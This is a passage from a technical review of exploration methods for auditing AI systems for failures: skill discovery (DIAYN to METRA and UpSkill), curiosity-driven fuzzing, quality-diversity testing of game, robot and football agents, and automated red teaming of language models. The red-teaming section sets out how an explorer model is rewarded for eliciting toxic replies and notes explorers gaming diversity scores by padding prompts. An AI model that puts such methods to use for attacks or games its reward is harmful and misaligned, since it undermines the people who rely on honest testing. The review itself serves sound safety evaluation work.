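Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-Constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, trace the problem to a property of mutual information: it stays the same when we rescale the states or transform them in any reversible way. Two skills that end a millimetre apart can therefore score as well as two that end a kilometre apart. Infinitely many solutions achieve the best score, and training tends to find the easiest, such as holding a joint at a certain angle rather than walking. When they trained DIAYN on a simulated four-legged robot, the robot learned to take up various postures without moving from place to place. Laskin and colleagues also found that DIAYN produced frozen poses on a two-legged and a four-legged robot.

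The reward also discourages exploration during training. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott et al., 2020) analyses an ideal agent with N skills and perfect estimates. The agent can earn up to log N in a familiar state (2 bits with four skills), but it earns 0 in a state it has never visited, because nothing yet links that state to a particular skill. A curiosity reward does the reverse and favours unfamiliar states. In a maze of rooms with narrow openings, the skill-discovery methods tested in the paper never got beyond the area that an untrained policy reached, and only divided that area among the skills.

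### The same score with and without failures

In the invented target, three mechanisms cause the failures. The first causes them in six of the 1,000 kinds of conversation, the second in three and the third in one. Suppose again that the explorer has four codes and can choose any kind of conversation.

| What the four skills do | H(S) | H(S\|Z) | I(S;Z) | Mechanisms found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each stays in one harmless conversation | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits | 0 |
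| Each covers 250 kinds evenly | 9.97 bits | 7.97 bits | 2 bits | 3 |
| Each stays in one of the six kinds that share a mechanism | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits | 1 |
| Two stay in those six, one in the three, one in the last | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits | 3 |

An obvious fix is to reward distinguishability only when the judge reports a failure. That rules out the first row and makes the second a poor choice, since only 1% of its conversations fail. But it doesn't distinguish between the last two rows. Of the 210 ways to place four skills in four of the ten failing kinds, only 63 (30%) expose all three mechanisms. Training is also unlikely to choose among them at random. The explorer will probably find the first mechanism first, because it appears in the most conversations. The easiest way to make the codes distinguishable is then to spread them across neighbouring conversations with the same fault.

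More codes would help, because with ten, the only way to reach the maximum of 3.32 bits is to give each failing kind its own skill, which exposes them all. But the auditor doesn't know that ten is the right number, and the argument holds only if the representation records just the kind of conversation. If it also records the target's wording, ten skills can reach 3.32 bits by eliciting the same false answer in ten different styles.

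Unlike surprise and coverage, mutual information gives no extra reward for random noise. If all four skills ask for ten coin tosses, the strings do not depend on the code, and the mutual information is 0. A single skill could settle on coin tosses, because the subject alone identifies it, but its reward would be no higher than in any other conversation.

### Behaviours that no code will select

The objective also undervalues strategies with unpredictable results, including some that an auditor would want. Suppose an explorer has three equally likely codes and three possible strategies. Strategy A always leads to one harmless conversation, and strategy B always leads to another. Strategy C leads to each of these conversations 45% of the time and triggers a failure that nothing else triggers the other 10% of the time.

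The mutual information is 0.72 bits if every strategy gets its own code, and 0.92 bits if A gets two codes and B gets one. Maximizing it therefore favors duplicating A, which is harmless, over including C, the only strategy that ever finds the failure. Letting the algorithm choose how often to use each code would barely help, because the best solution would then use C in about one of every 2,600 conversations.

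When random actions get no extra reward and the code probabilities are fixed, a mixture of two behaviours never scores higher than the better of the two. There is therefore always a best solution in which every skill is an unmixed policy, and each of these policies maximises some reward that depends on the state. Strategy C also maximises such a reward, one given only for the failure, yet no code selects it. So even after perfect training, an auditor can't assume that a set of skills includes the best policy for every failure.

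### Exploring before defining the skills

Campos and colleagues separate the search for states from the division into skills. Their method, EDL, has three stages:

1. Collect states that cover the environment evenly, by whatever means.
2. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to assign every state to one of a few codes. Its decoder supplies q(s|z), the probability of each state under code z.
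3. Train a policy to reach the states that belong to its code, with the reward log q(s|z).

This is the second form of the mutual information. Since the first stage fixes the distribution of states, H(S) no longer depends on the policy, and only the q(s|z) term remains. Rewards in new places are no longer zero, because the decoder has already learned from those places.

In mazes where the earlier methods stayed near the start, EDL's skills spread over the whole area. EDL also learned similar skills when the researchers moved the starting point, whereas the earlier methods learned completely different ones.

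EDL assumes that the exploration problem is already solved, but exploration is most of an auditor's work. The exploration method that Campos and colleagues used failed in the maze with narrow openings, so they drew the states from an oracle with access to the whole maze. An auditor with an oracle that could list all 1,000 kinds of conversation, including those where the target fails, would have little left to search for.

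However, the first stage can also use existing data. EDL needs only the states, not the actions that led to them, so a collection of bad replies would be enough even without the prompts. The skills would then learn to bring about known kinds of failure, perhaps through new prompts, but not to find unknown ones.

### Adding a reward for coverage

CIC, the method of Laskin and colleagues, keeps exploration and skill learning together but rewards state entropy directly. It trains two encoders on batches of experience, one that turns a transition (a state and the state that followed) into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a code. Training makes each code's list similar to the list for the transition it produced and different from the lists for the other transitions in the batch. The policy then receives a nearest-neighbour reward much like Liu and Abbeel's, computed from the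 encoded transitions.

CIC uses lists of 64 numbers as codes, instead of a few discrete options. When the lists had fewer than about ten numbers, CIC did no better than earlier methods such as DIAYN.

On *URLB*, where expert performance is 1, CIC scored 0.77 after adapting to the tasks. The best earlier skill-discovery method scored 0.43, DIAYN 0.40 and the best methods of any other kind 0.65. A comparison of rewards in the same paper suggests that rewarding distinguishable skills does not explain CIC's lead. The best version rewarded only coverage and averaged 0.78. When Laskin and colleagues added the discriminator's score to that reward, the average fell to 0.62.

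The codes still mattered, since the policy collapsed when the researchers removed the training that matched codes with transitions. They seem to have helped by shaping the representation. Random details that do not depend on the code do not help with the matching, so training does little to make the encoder keep them. This might protect CIC from some of the noise that attracts other coverage methods, though Laskin and colleagues did not test that.

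For the invented target, adding state entropy would move the explorer from the first row of the table towards the second. As with any coverage reward, the result would depend on the representation.

### Rewarding distance between skills

Seohong Park and various colleagues developed three methods that pay skills for being far apart. The first, LSD, begins with mutual information. Suppose the discriminator guesses the code from the displacement between the first state s₀ and the last state s_T, using a learned representation φ. With Δ = φ(s_T) − φ(s₀) and a Gaussian discriminator, the reward is

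log q(z|s₀, s_T) = Δᵀz − ½‖Δ‖² + constant

The term Δᵀz grows when the agent moves in the direction that the code specifies. The second term penalises long displacements, and so holds the skills back. Park and colleagues drop it, but then φ could inflate any tiny movement into a huge number. They therefore add a constraint:

maximise the average of Δᵀz, subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

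Distances in the representation φ can no longer exceed the actual distances between states. If z has length 1, a skill that moves one metre can earn at most 1, and a skill that moves 100 metres can earn up to 100. The total reward is also the sum of the rewards for each step, (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz, where s′ is the state after s.

LSD differs less from mutual-information methods than it first seems, because its derivation keeps half of a mutual-information bound and replaces the other half with a limit on the representation. Its success is therefore evidence for taking distance into account, but little evidence against using a code and measuring how well behaviour matches it.

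Ordinary distance has its own easy solutions. A robot arm can cover a lot of distance by waving about without touching anything. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, replace it with a measure of how unusual a transition is for the current skills:

d(s, s′) = (s′ − μ(s))ᵀ Σ(s)⁻¹ (s′ − μ(s))

A model trained alongside the policy predicts the mean μ and covariance Σ of the next state. If the arm's position typically varies by 1 cm per step and a cup's by 0.01 cm, an unexpected 1 cm movement counts as 1 for the arm and 10,000 for the cup. As the agent learns to move the cup, that movement becomes less unusual and its distance shrinks, so the agent turns to something harder.

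In a simulated kitchen with 13 possible tasks, 16 skills trained with this method, CSD, completed ten tasks on average. LSD completed two, DIAYN completed four, and a method based on the second form of mutual information completed none. This was mostly because their skills only changed the arm's position. CSD's distances for a sliding cabinet, a kettle and a microwave fell as the agent mastered each one.

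This changing distance is perhaps the most attractive of the three ideas for an audit. A new kind of failure would be far from everything the explorer usually gets, and would move closer once a skill could produce it reliably. Park and colleagues also prove that any non-negative function can serve as d, because the constraint turns it into a proper distance. An auditor could in principle use the difference between two replies' attribution signatures as d, which would reward skills for producing replies with different causes, but would first need to make signatures comparable across prompts of different lengths.

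Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, measure distance by time, as the smallest number of steps from one state to another. This works even when states are images, for which differences between pixels mean little. They replace mutual information with

I_W(S;Z) = W(p(s,z), p(s)p(z))

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance over which we would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Here it compares the actual pairs of states and codes with pairs that have nothing to do with each other. In practice the reward per step is the same as LSD's, with the constraint that neighbouring states lie at most 1 apart in the representation.

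On the 10 × 10 grid, the four cells around the starting point are 2 steps apart, while the four corners are 9 or 18 steps apart. Mutual information is 2 bits in both cases, but METRA's objective is higher for the corners.

METRA was the first method of its kind to teach a simulated quadruped and humanoid varied ways of moving from camera images alone. It also covered more ground than methods that reward only surprise or coverage, even when the researchers counted every place those methods had visited during training. The researchers explain that a pure exploration method can keep finding new combinations of joint angles forever without the robot going anywhere.

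Whether steps are a useful measure for conversations depends on what counts as a state. An explorer can open with any subject, so all 1,000 kinds of conversation in the invented target are one message away, and METRA would not favor any of them over the others. Steps are more informative for failures that take many messages to reach. If the representation tracks the target's growing compliance, full compliance is one of the farthest points the explorer can reach, and a skill would earn a reward for every message that moves the conversation closer to it.

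METRA also treats distance as the same in both directions, which Park and colleagues list as a limitation. This assumption easily fails in conversations, where one message may make a target respond more cautiously and ten more may not reverse the change.

### Choosing which differences count

An auditor who already knows which differences matter can build that knowledge into the objective. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest giving the discriminator only some function f(s) of the state, which changes the objective to I(f(S);Z). When they gave it only the centre of mass of a four-legged robot, the skills had to move the whole body, and performance on a navigation task improved.

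In the invented target, the ideal f would return the mechanism behind each failure. Four skills that all use the same mechanism would then score 0 bits instead of 2. Reaching the maximum of 1.5 bits would require all three mechanisms, with two skills sharing one. If f returned the same value for the second and third mechanisms, the maximum would be 1 bit, and four skills could reach it without triggering the third.

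A language model could serve as such a guide by describing or embedding each reply, but it would have the same kind of drawback. Skills would be rewarded only for differences that the descriptions or embeddings capture. Hand-picked features have this drawback too. Park and colleagues note in their LSD paper that a discriminator given only a robot's coordinates neglects every behaviour except moving around. A language model guide could easily miss the same unanticipated failures as the auditor.

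### A language model with five strategies

*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained language models with a mutual-information reward, adapting a method from *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an analysis of mutual-information skill learning. The reward was meant to improve the chance that at least one of several attempts at a mathematics problem is correct, because ordinary training on correct answers tends to make the attempts alike.

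Every prompt begins with "Strategy" and a number z from 1 to 5. No separate discriminator is necessary, because the model itself can calculate how probable its response would have been under each number. For a response with tokens y₁ to y_T to a problem x, the reward is

r = Σₜ log [p(yₜ | x, z, earlier tokens) / p̄(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)]

where p̄ is the plain average of the probabilities under all five numbers. Training adds this reward, with a weight, to a reward for the correct answer.

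In a small test, a tiny model received three digits and had to combine two of them to make the third. After ordinary training, it solved 79.3% of problems whether it had one attempt or five, because all five attempts were identical. With UpSkill, a single attempt succeeded only 39.0% of the time, but at least one of five succeeded 89.7% of the time. Different number labels had come to stand for different operations, with one used only for division and remainders.

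The main experiment used 2,000 grade-school word problems for training and 500 others for testing. Each cell shows the success rate for one attempt, then the chance that at least one of five attempts is correct. Both figures come from the best run of each kind.

| Model | Before training | Reward for correct answers | With UpSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 53.4% / 86.0% | 58.5% / 89.8% | 64.7% / 93.0% |
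| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77.0% / 90.4% | 84.2% / 93.2% | 78.0% / 94.0% |
| Distilled R1, 1.5 billion | 31.2% / 70.4% | 36.2% / 75.6% | 20.4% / 60.6% |

Qwen clearly improved. With five attempts, Llama's advantage over ordinary training was four problems out of 500, and its single attempts were noticeably worse. The R1 model got worse with both one and five attempts. The published results leave out runs that collapsed or in which the mutual-information reward did not rise, so they cover only five of the 12 combinations of model and settings that used that reward. A common cause of collapse was that the model learned a different kind of gibberish for each number. Different kinds of gibberish, like a robot's frozen poses, are very easy to tell apart.

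The successful runs produced milder versions of the same thing. One Qwen model answered in Spanish, in Chinese or in programming syntax, depending on the number. One Llama model was tidy under one number, long-winded under another and chaotic under a third. Shah and colleagues print two full responses to a laundry problem, each from a different strategy. Both use the same three calculations, and one just writes out equations with letters.

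The formula probably encourages such differences. An exact calculation of mutual information would weight the five numbers by how well each fits the text so far, and the total could not exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats. UpSkill weights all five equally at every token, so each token can earn up to 1.61. Shah and colleagues report an average of 8.05 for one Qwen run with a weight of 1, about five times what mutual information allows. Under exact mutual information, one Spanish word would be enough to identify the strategy and later ones would add almost nothing to the reward, but UpSkill rewards every further Spanish word as well.

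They tried to reward differences in meaning instead, by estimating the mutual information between the number and an embedding of the whole response. This made training unstable, and some of Qwen's strategies became incoherent or repetitive. The estimate used only 30 responses per problem, which is very few for an embedding with so many features. Using more strategies, 10 or 20, did not increase the chance of at least one correct answer either.

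UpSkill also includes a theorem that links mutual information to success over several attempts. For example, if two attempts each have a 50% chance of success, at least one succeeds 75% of the time. If one has a 90% chance and the other 10%, the average is the same, but at least one succeeds 91% of the time. To guarantee a gain, the theorem assumes that the more a strategy changes the model's responses, the more it changes the chance of success. But answering in Spanish can change every word without changing the chance of success. For an auditor, the corresponding assumption would be that skills with different replies expose different faults, which an audit would have to establish.

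These experiments, from DIAYN to UpSkill, measured coverage, performance on later tasks or correct answers, but none measured how many known failure mechanisms the skills recovered. UpSkill's test with three digits came closest, since the possible operations were known in advance and the codes divided them up. But in that test, changing a single token usually changed the calculation, so the model had few ways to make its strategies look different without changing what they did.

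## Results on games, robots and other simulated agents

Simulators offer a cleaner test of exploration methods than conversations with a language model. A few lines of code can detect a failure such as a collision between two planes. The simulator also logs every position and speed, which the exploration method can use directly to represent each state. After a repair, a tester can rerun the same scenario or repeat the whole search to see which failures remain.

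Even so, the judge's verdicts can go out of date. Testers often take known failures from an agent's training log, but the agent kept learning after those entries were recorded. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran logged scenarios with the finished agents. The verdict changed in 2.0% of cases for a parking car, 7.9% for a humanoid robot that had to stay upright, and 10.0% for a self-driving car. These changes lowered the parking car's failure rate from 2.6% to 1.4%.

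### Curious agents in video games

Game studios were early users of curiosity-driven testing because modern maps are too large for human testers to explore fully. They test games rather than AI models, but the search problem is similar. In *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021) trained 320 agents in parallel on a map 500 metres square, with climbable walls, elevators and long sequences of jumps. The agents were rewarded only for novelty. A position counted as new if it was more than 5 metres from every recorded one, and its reward fell steadily from 0.5 to zero over 500 visits. New runs usually started from rarely visited positions.

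The curious agents covered 90% of the map in about 24 hours. Agents that moved at random started their runs in the same way but reached only the easy areas. The curious agents left the map through a wall segment that the researchers had deliberately made passable, and they also found faults that nobody had planted. In one place, agents got stuck between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the air and out of the map. In another, they climbed a wall that players were supposed to pass by elevator.

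Storing every route would have taken too many resources, so the system saved a route only if it crossed a boundary drawn by a designer, at a point well away from earlier saved crossings. It also flagged positions where unusually many runs ended, since players might get stuck there.

Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues (2022), in *CCPT*, replaced the boundaries with demonstrations. They chose four places that were hard to reach and recorded six intended routes to each. Their agents received

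reward = α × curiosity + (1 − α) × imitation + a reward for reaching the place

The curiosity term came from random network distillation. The algorithm drew α at random for each run and gave the agent its value, so α worked rather like a skill code, with behaviours ranging from close imitation to free exploration. A filter then selected runs that had an α of at least 0.5, reached the place and had a high average curiosity score. These runs had arrived by routes unlike the intended ones, possibly by exploiting a fault.

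| Training | States visited (millions) | Bugs found | Bugs highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPT | 1.91 | 13 | 13 |
| Equal mix of curiosity and imitation | 1.14 | 7 | 7 |
| Curiosity only | 2.39 | 10 | 3 |
| Imitation only | 0.84 | 1 | 0 |

Curiosity alone visited the most states but found ten bugs, three fewer than CCPT, and someone would still have had to search the data to find seven of those ten. The researchers had put the bugs into the map and knew their causes, so the bug count is closer to a count of mechanisms than most results in this field. However, CCPT needs a separate experiment for each area, and Sestini and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss bugs far from the demonstrated routes.

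### How CureFuzz searches for crashes

He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, applied curiosity to testing AI models that control vehicles and robots. Their method, CureFuzz, does not train a policy to explore. It is a fuzzer that makes small changes to scenarios:

1. It collects random scenarios, for up to two hours.
2. It picks one, favouring those with high "energy", and changes it slightly, for example by moving another car.
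3. The target runs through the new scenario. For every state along the way, CureFuzz computes the bonus from random network distillation, which is the error one network makes in copying another with fixed random weights. The scenario's novelty is the average of these errors.
4. If the target crashes, CureFuzz records the scenario. Otherwise it keeps the scenario for further changes if its novelty exceeds a threshold, or if the target earned less reward than in the original scenario.

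The energy of a scenario is

E = e^(−αr) + e^(βi) + γd

where r is the reward the target earned, i is the novelty, and d measures how far the final state moves when the starting conditions change slightly. The constants α, β and γ set the scale of each part. CureFuzz therefore favours scenarios that the target handles badly, that are unfamiliar, or that could easily have ended differently.

Experiments by He and colleagues compared CureFuzz with two other methods, MDPFuzz and G-Model, on five targets across four tasks. Two targets drove a car in a simulated city, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating an expert. The third was ACAS Xu, a system of 45 neural networks that steers aircraft away from collisions. The fourth moved several agents towards landmarks without letting them collide, and the fifth controlled a two-legged robot on an obstacle course. MDPFuzz is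 a fuzzer that estimates how common a sequence of states is but concentrates on scenarios close to a crash. G-Model generates scenarios and judges novelty only by the final state. Each search ran for 12 hours, and the table gives averages over five searches.

| Target | MDPFuzz: crashes / types | G-Model | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, reinforcement learning | 120 / 30 | 158 / 21 | 295 / 89 | 46 / 27 |
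| Car, imitation | 86 / 22 | 113 / 23 | 181 / 60 | 53 / 24 |
| Aircraft | 183 / 9 | 138 / 7 | 268 / 17 | 46 / 8 |
| Agents and landmarks | 52 / 52 | 185 / 185 | 85 / 85 | 29 / 29 |
| Two-legged robot | 126 / 126 | 281 / 281 | 658 / 658 | 367 / 367 |

CureFuzz found the most crashes for every target except the agents with landmarks, and it did much worse without its curiosity component. The evidence on variety is harder to read. To count types, He and colleagues divided each dimension of the state space into segments and counted the grid cells that contained a crash. The table uses 100 segments per dimension. For the first car, CureFuzz's lead over MDPFuzz is then 89.4 to 29.8, but it shrinks to 30.2 to 17.8 with ten segments and to 10.0 to 9.0 with five. (The obstacle courses are already discrete and needed no grid.)

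A fine grid can also make near-duplicates look distinct. G-Model's 185 crashes between agents count as almost 185 types, but a plot of the agents' positions shows the crashes bunched near the edge of the arena, so they could easily have a single cause.

CureFuzz found more types of crash partly because it found more crashes. For the first car, it found about a sixth as many crashes without curiosity, and just under a third as many types. This does not show that curiosity reduced variety, because larger samples tend to contain more repeats. A fairer test would compare the number of types in equally large samples of crashes.

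### What the 73% reduction shows

He and colleagues repaired only the aircraft system. They took the search with the median number of crashes, worked out by hand what the system should have done in each scenario, and trained it further on those answers. When they ran CureFuzz again, it found 55 crashes of four types, which they report as a 73% reduction. A 73% reduction would mean about 204 crashes before the repair, well below the five-search average of 268, so the exact size of the improvement is unclear.

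The crashes were evidently useful as training data, but the researchers trained on all of them at once, so the result provides little evidence about which mechanisms caused them. One fault may have caused nearly all the crashes, or a dozen faults may each have become rarer. The remaining 55 crashes could come from a partly repaired fault, a separate mechanism, or side effects of the extra training. The researchers could have distinguished these cases by training on the crashes in one grid cell and rerunning the crashes in the others.

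We also cannot credit the repair to curiosity, because He et al. did not try the same training with crashes found by MDPFuzz or random search. Those crashes might have worked just as well.

### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search keeps the best example found of each of many kinds. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, by Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), applies it to trained agents, one of which lands a simulated spacecraft. The best-known version, MAP-Elites, works like this:

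1. The tester chooses a few features of behaviour and divides their range into a grid. For the spacecraft, these are its horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground.
2. The algorithm runs some random tests and puts each into the cell that matches the resulting behaviour, along with a score. Here the score is higher when the spacecraft earns less reward.
3. It picks a stored test, makes a slightly changed copy and runs it.
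4. If the copy belongs in an empty cell, it goes in. If the cell is occupied, the copy replaces the occupant, called an elite, only if it has a higher score.
5. The algorithm repeats steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

Suppose a cell holds a test on which the spacecraft earned −50. A new test in the same cell replaces it if the spacecraft earns −80, but not if it earns −20. A test on which the spacecraft earns +100 is still stored if it leads to a landing that no stored test has produced.

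A novelty reward favors tests that differ from earlier ones, whether or not the target does badly on them, and it shrinks as similar tests are repeated. In MAP-Elites, a new kind of test can enter an empty cell, but after that only a test on which the target does worse can replace it. Because tests compete only within their own cell, a mild failure of an unusual kind is kept alongside severe failures in other cells and can be a starting point for later tests. The tester also doesn't have to choose a weight for novelty against failure. Random noise can still fill cells if the features record it, but the number of cells is limited.

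Mazouni and colleagues compared MAP-Elites, novelty search (which ignores the score), MDPFuzz and random testing, giving each method 5,000 tests per agent. For the spacecraft, MAP-Elites found up to 206% more failures than random testing, and novelty search found up to 152% more. For a two-legged robot, novelty search found 56% more failures than random testing, and MAP-Elites found 30% more. For a taxi on a grid, MAP-Elites found up to 12% more failures than random testing, while novelty search found 23% fewer.

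MAP-Elites also filled 189% more cells with failures in the spacecraft test, but neither method clearly beat random testing on this measure for the robot or the taxi. The final states of the failed landings were up to 30% closer together than with random testing. The researchers think the spacecraft first touched down in many different places, then slid and hit the same edge of the landscape. These count as many kinds of failure if they are grouped by where the spacecraft first touched down, but one repair might remove most of them.

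### Weaknesses of trained football agents

In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) used MAP-Elites to test TiZero, a system that had learned simulated eleven-a-side football in 45 days of large-scale training. Each test was a starting position for 20 players and the ball. The MAP-Elites grid divided the ball's position into 160 cells and repeated them for each of 51 other systems (48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots), which made 8,160 cells in total.

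The score was an estimate of regret, the amount by which TiZero fell short of the best possible result. TiZero played against one of the 51 other players and then, from the same starting position, against a copy of itself in that player's place. TiZero's opponent got 1 for scoring a goal, −1 for conceding one and 0 if there was no goal. The regret was the other player's result minus the copy's, averaged over four repetitions.

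Adding regret to a judge helps separate mistakes from hopeless situations. If a weaker player scores from a position where TiZero does not, TiZero could have done better. This happened in about 90% of the positions the search produced. On entirely random positions, the average regret was slightly below zero because TiZero was usually the stronger player.

The researchers then watched the highest-scoring positions and described what went wrong. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal, and took shots from narrow angles. It also always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an opponent with the ball could walk past three defenders.

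These descriptions are closer to mechanisms than the cells are. A habit of passing to offside players could cause failures in dozens of cells, and two unrelated mistakes could occur with the ball in the same place. People had to sort the examples the search found. Samvelyan and colleagues leave training on these weaknesses to future work. Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), also applies evolutionary search to prompts for language models.

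### Cells based on a robot model's own activations

The grids described so far use features chosen by people. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the features from the target model. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. The paper's method, Q-DEG, keeps the instruction fixed and varies 25 numbers that describe the scene, such as object positions, camera angle, lighting and colours. If the changed scene no longer matches the instruction, for instance because a bowl has moved away from the plate it should be "next to", an optimiser makes the smallest correction that restores the match.

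For each scene, Q-DEG records the model's activations at the start of the run, in the last layer before the action output. It reduces them to two numbers, which place the scene in a 100 × 100 grid. Q-DEG therefore treats two scenes as different if the model's first internal response to them is different.

The model tries each scene four times. The search earns the failure rate f minus a threshold t that belongs to the cell, and the threshold then rises:

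reward = f − t, then t ← 0.9t + 0.1 × max(f, t)

If a cell keeps yielding scenes with a failure rate of 0.75, the reward is 0.75 for the first scene and 0.29 for the tenth. This decline favors moving on to other cells after finding failures in one.

Q-DEG sets f to zero when all four attempts at a scene fail, because it is meant to find scenes that the model can sometimes handle. This rule excludes impossible scenes, but it also discards many serious failures. If the model's true failure rate on a scene is 90%, all four attempts will fail about 66% of the time. An auditor looking for a fault that appears every time would have to drop the rule and find another way to check that a scene is possible, perhaps with a reference model, as in the football study.

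The two numbers also keep only about half of the variation in the activations, and a fault that arises once the arm is moving may leave no trace in the first response. Zhao and colleagues measured the variety of the results by using a separate image model to compare how the scenes looked. With 3,200 attempts per search, Q-DEG's scenes were more varied by this measure than those from random changes or from CMA-ES, an optimiser that only maximised failures.

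They then trained the models further on the models' own successful attempts in the scenes from each search, and tested them on held-out scenes. The table gives success rates for two of the three models.

| Model and test scenes | Before | After training on CMA-ES scenes | After training on Q-DEG scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, CMA-ES scenes | 45.8% | 48.3% | 75.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Q-DEG scenes | 47.2% | 55.6% | 69.1% |
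| π0.5, CMA-ES scenes | 55.0% | 69.2% | 58.0% |
| π0.5, Q-DEG scenes | 38.0% | 70.5% | 81.8% |

The third model, π0-FAST, improved its success rate on Q-DEG's scenes only from 54.8% to 56.1%. All three models also became slightly worse at the original tasks.

This table resembles the definition of a mechanism by intervention, since it shows how each repair affects failures found by another method. For π0.5, training on CMA-ES's scenes fixed many of Q-DEG's failures, while training on Q-DEG's scenes fixed few of CMA-ES's. The two sets may therefore share some causes, and CMA-ES's may have others that the Q-DEG repair doesn't fix. But for OpenVLA-OFT, the Q-DEG repair worked far better on CMA-ES's scenes than the CMA-ES repair did. This is probably because varied data improved training, not because of which failures share a cause. Each set also mixes failures from many cells, so the table can't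 show whether two cells have the same mechanism.

A test with a physical arm hints that failures in many cells might share a cause. When the arm had to reach for a bowl beside a plate, a model without this extra training often moved it to the same empty spot to the upper right of the bowl. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to positions in its training data. Such a fault could cause failures under many combinations of lighting, colour and camera angle.

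### Distinct failures with only 50 tests

*DreamTest* tries to predict failures before running the simulator, with no reward for novelty. Xu and colleagues train a world model on the log of an agent's training and use it to predict how a new scenario would unfold, including the agent's actions. They score each scenario by multiplying the predicted chance of failure at each step by the probability that the run ends there, summing over all steps, and averaging over several predicted runs. In the simplest search, they score 3,000 random scenarios and run the 50 highest-scoring ones in the simulator.

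A combination of ten world models, using the best search for each task, found an average of 14.5 new failures in 50 tests for the parking car, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 for the self-driving car. The best competing predictors found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, though the difference for the humanoid could be due to chance.

To count distinct behaviours, Xu and colleagues recorded how each failure unfolded: the path of the parking car, the height of the humanoid's torso, or the self-driving car's distance from the centre of the road. They grouped these records into k clusters and counted how many clusters the failures from each search covered. Because any single k would be arbitrary, they repeated this for every k from 2 to 40. When each method tested its highest-scoring random scenarios, DreamTest covered the most clusters at almost every k, but several competitors did better on the self-driving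 car when k was small. As with CureFuzz, DreamTest may have covered more clusters partly because it found more failures.

On the same car, a narrow search guided by a good predictor mostly repeated known failures. A genetic algorithm started from failures in the training log and altered them to raise DreamTest's score. On average, 36.8 of its 50 tests failed, but 33.0 of those were exact copies of logged failures, and the 3.8 new ones covered only 1.1 clusters. Testing the highest-scoring random scenarios instead produced fewer failures in total, but 12.2 were new and covered 4.8 clusters. With the genetic algorithm, less accurate predictors covered more clusters than DreamTest, perhaps because their errors pushed the search away from the known failures.

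### What counts as distinct, and who checked the causes

| Study | What makes two finds distinct | Repair tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gordillo and colleagues | routes cross a boundary at different points | individual faults in the map |
| Sestini and colleagues | they exploit different bugs | none |
| He and colleagues | crashes fall in different cells of the state space | one, trained on all crashes together |
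| Mazouni and colleagues | behaviour falls in different cells, or final states lie far apart | none |
| Samvelyan and colleagues | the ball starts in a different place, or another player does better | none |
| Zhao and colleagues | the model's first internal response differs | one for each search method |
| Xu and colleagues | the failures unfold differently over time | none |

Only Gordillo and colleagues changed one suspected cause at a time. After they adjusted the slope of the wall that agents had climbed, the elevator was the only way up. That confirms the cause of one fault, but the fault was in a game map, where a designer can see the slope and change it. In the studies of trained agents, no part was as simple to adjust. Xu and colleagues state that new failures and behaviour clusters are only proxies for distinct faults and root causes.

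In the missing experiment, the researchers would repair the target using failures from one cell or cluster, then rerun the failures from every other one, along with ordinary scenarios to check for damage. They would repeat this for each cell and record the results in a table with one row and one column per cell. Two cells whose repairs remove each other's failures would probably share a mechanism. For the aircraft system, with about 17 occupied cells, this would take 17 rounds of training and 289 sets of reruns. Most of the work would be in the training, because someone would have to find the correct action for each crash, but He and colleagues had already done that for one search.

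## Results on searching for failure-inducing prompts in language models

To reward an explorer for finding varied failures in a language model, a tester must first decide how to compare texts, and much of the research on automated red teaming since 2024 has been about that decision. Crashes in a driving simulator are easy to compare because the simulator records where every car is, but with a language model the tester has only a prompt and a reply.

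### Scores for the variety of prompts

Most of this work uses two scores to measure how varied the prompts are. Self-BLEU measures how many of a prompt's word sequences also occur in the other prompts. For example, "Which planet is largest?" and "Which planet is smallest?" share two of their three two-word sequences. Researchers usually subtract the result from 1, so a higher number means more variety. The second score is the average distance between the prompts' sentence embeddings, based on their cosine similarity.

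An explorer can raise these diversity scores without finding anything new. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that their explorer could easily do this by adding arbitrary text to its prompts, so they penalised long prompts. Scores also depend on the set-up, so they are not comparable across papers. Curiosity-driven red teaming got an average embedding distance of 0.08 in that paper and 0.36 in another group's experiments.

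Even within one paper, the comparison can be unfair if one method finds more failures than another. To address this, Hong and colleagues drew 100 random subsets of 100 prompts from each method's successes and averaged the scores. The CureFuzz experiments did not include this step.

### The reward in curiosity-driven red teaming

The explorer of Hong and colleagues was GPT-2, a model with only 137 million parameters. It received a short text z, such as three sample instructions, and wrote a prompt x, to which the target replied with y. Its reward was

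R(y) − β log[π(x|z)/π₀(x|z)] − λ log π(x|z) + B₁(x) + B₂(x)

- R(y) is the judge's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the reply is toxic.
- The second term penalises the explorer π for drifting from its original version π₀, the remedy that Perez and colleagues had already tried. Its weight β was 0.001.
- The third term is an entropy bonus, which pays more for prompts that the explorer was unlikely to write. Its weight λ was 0.01.
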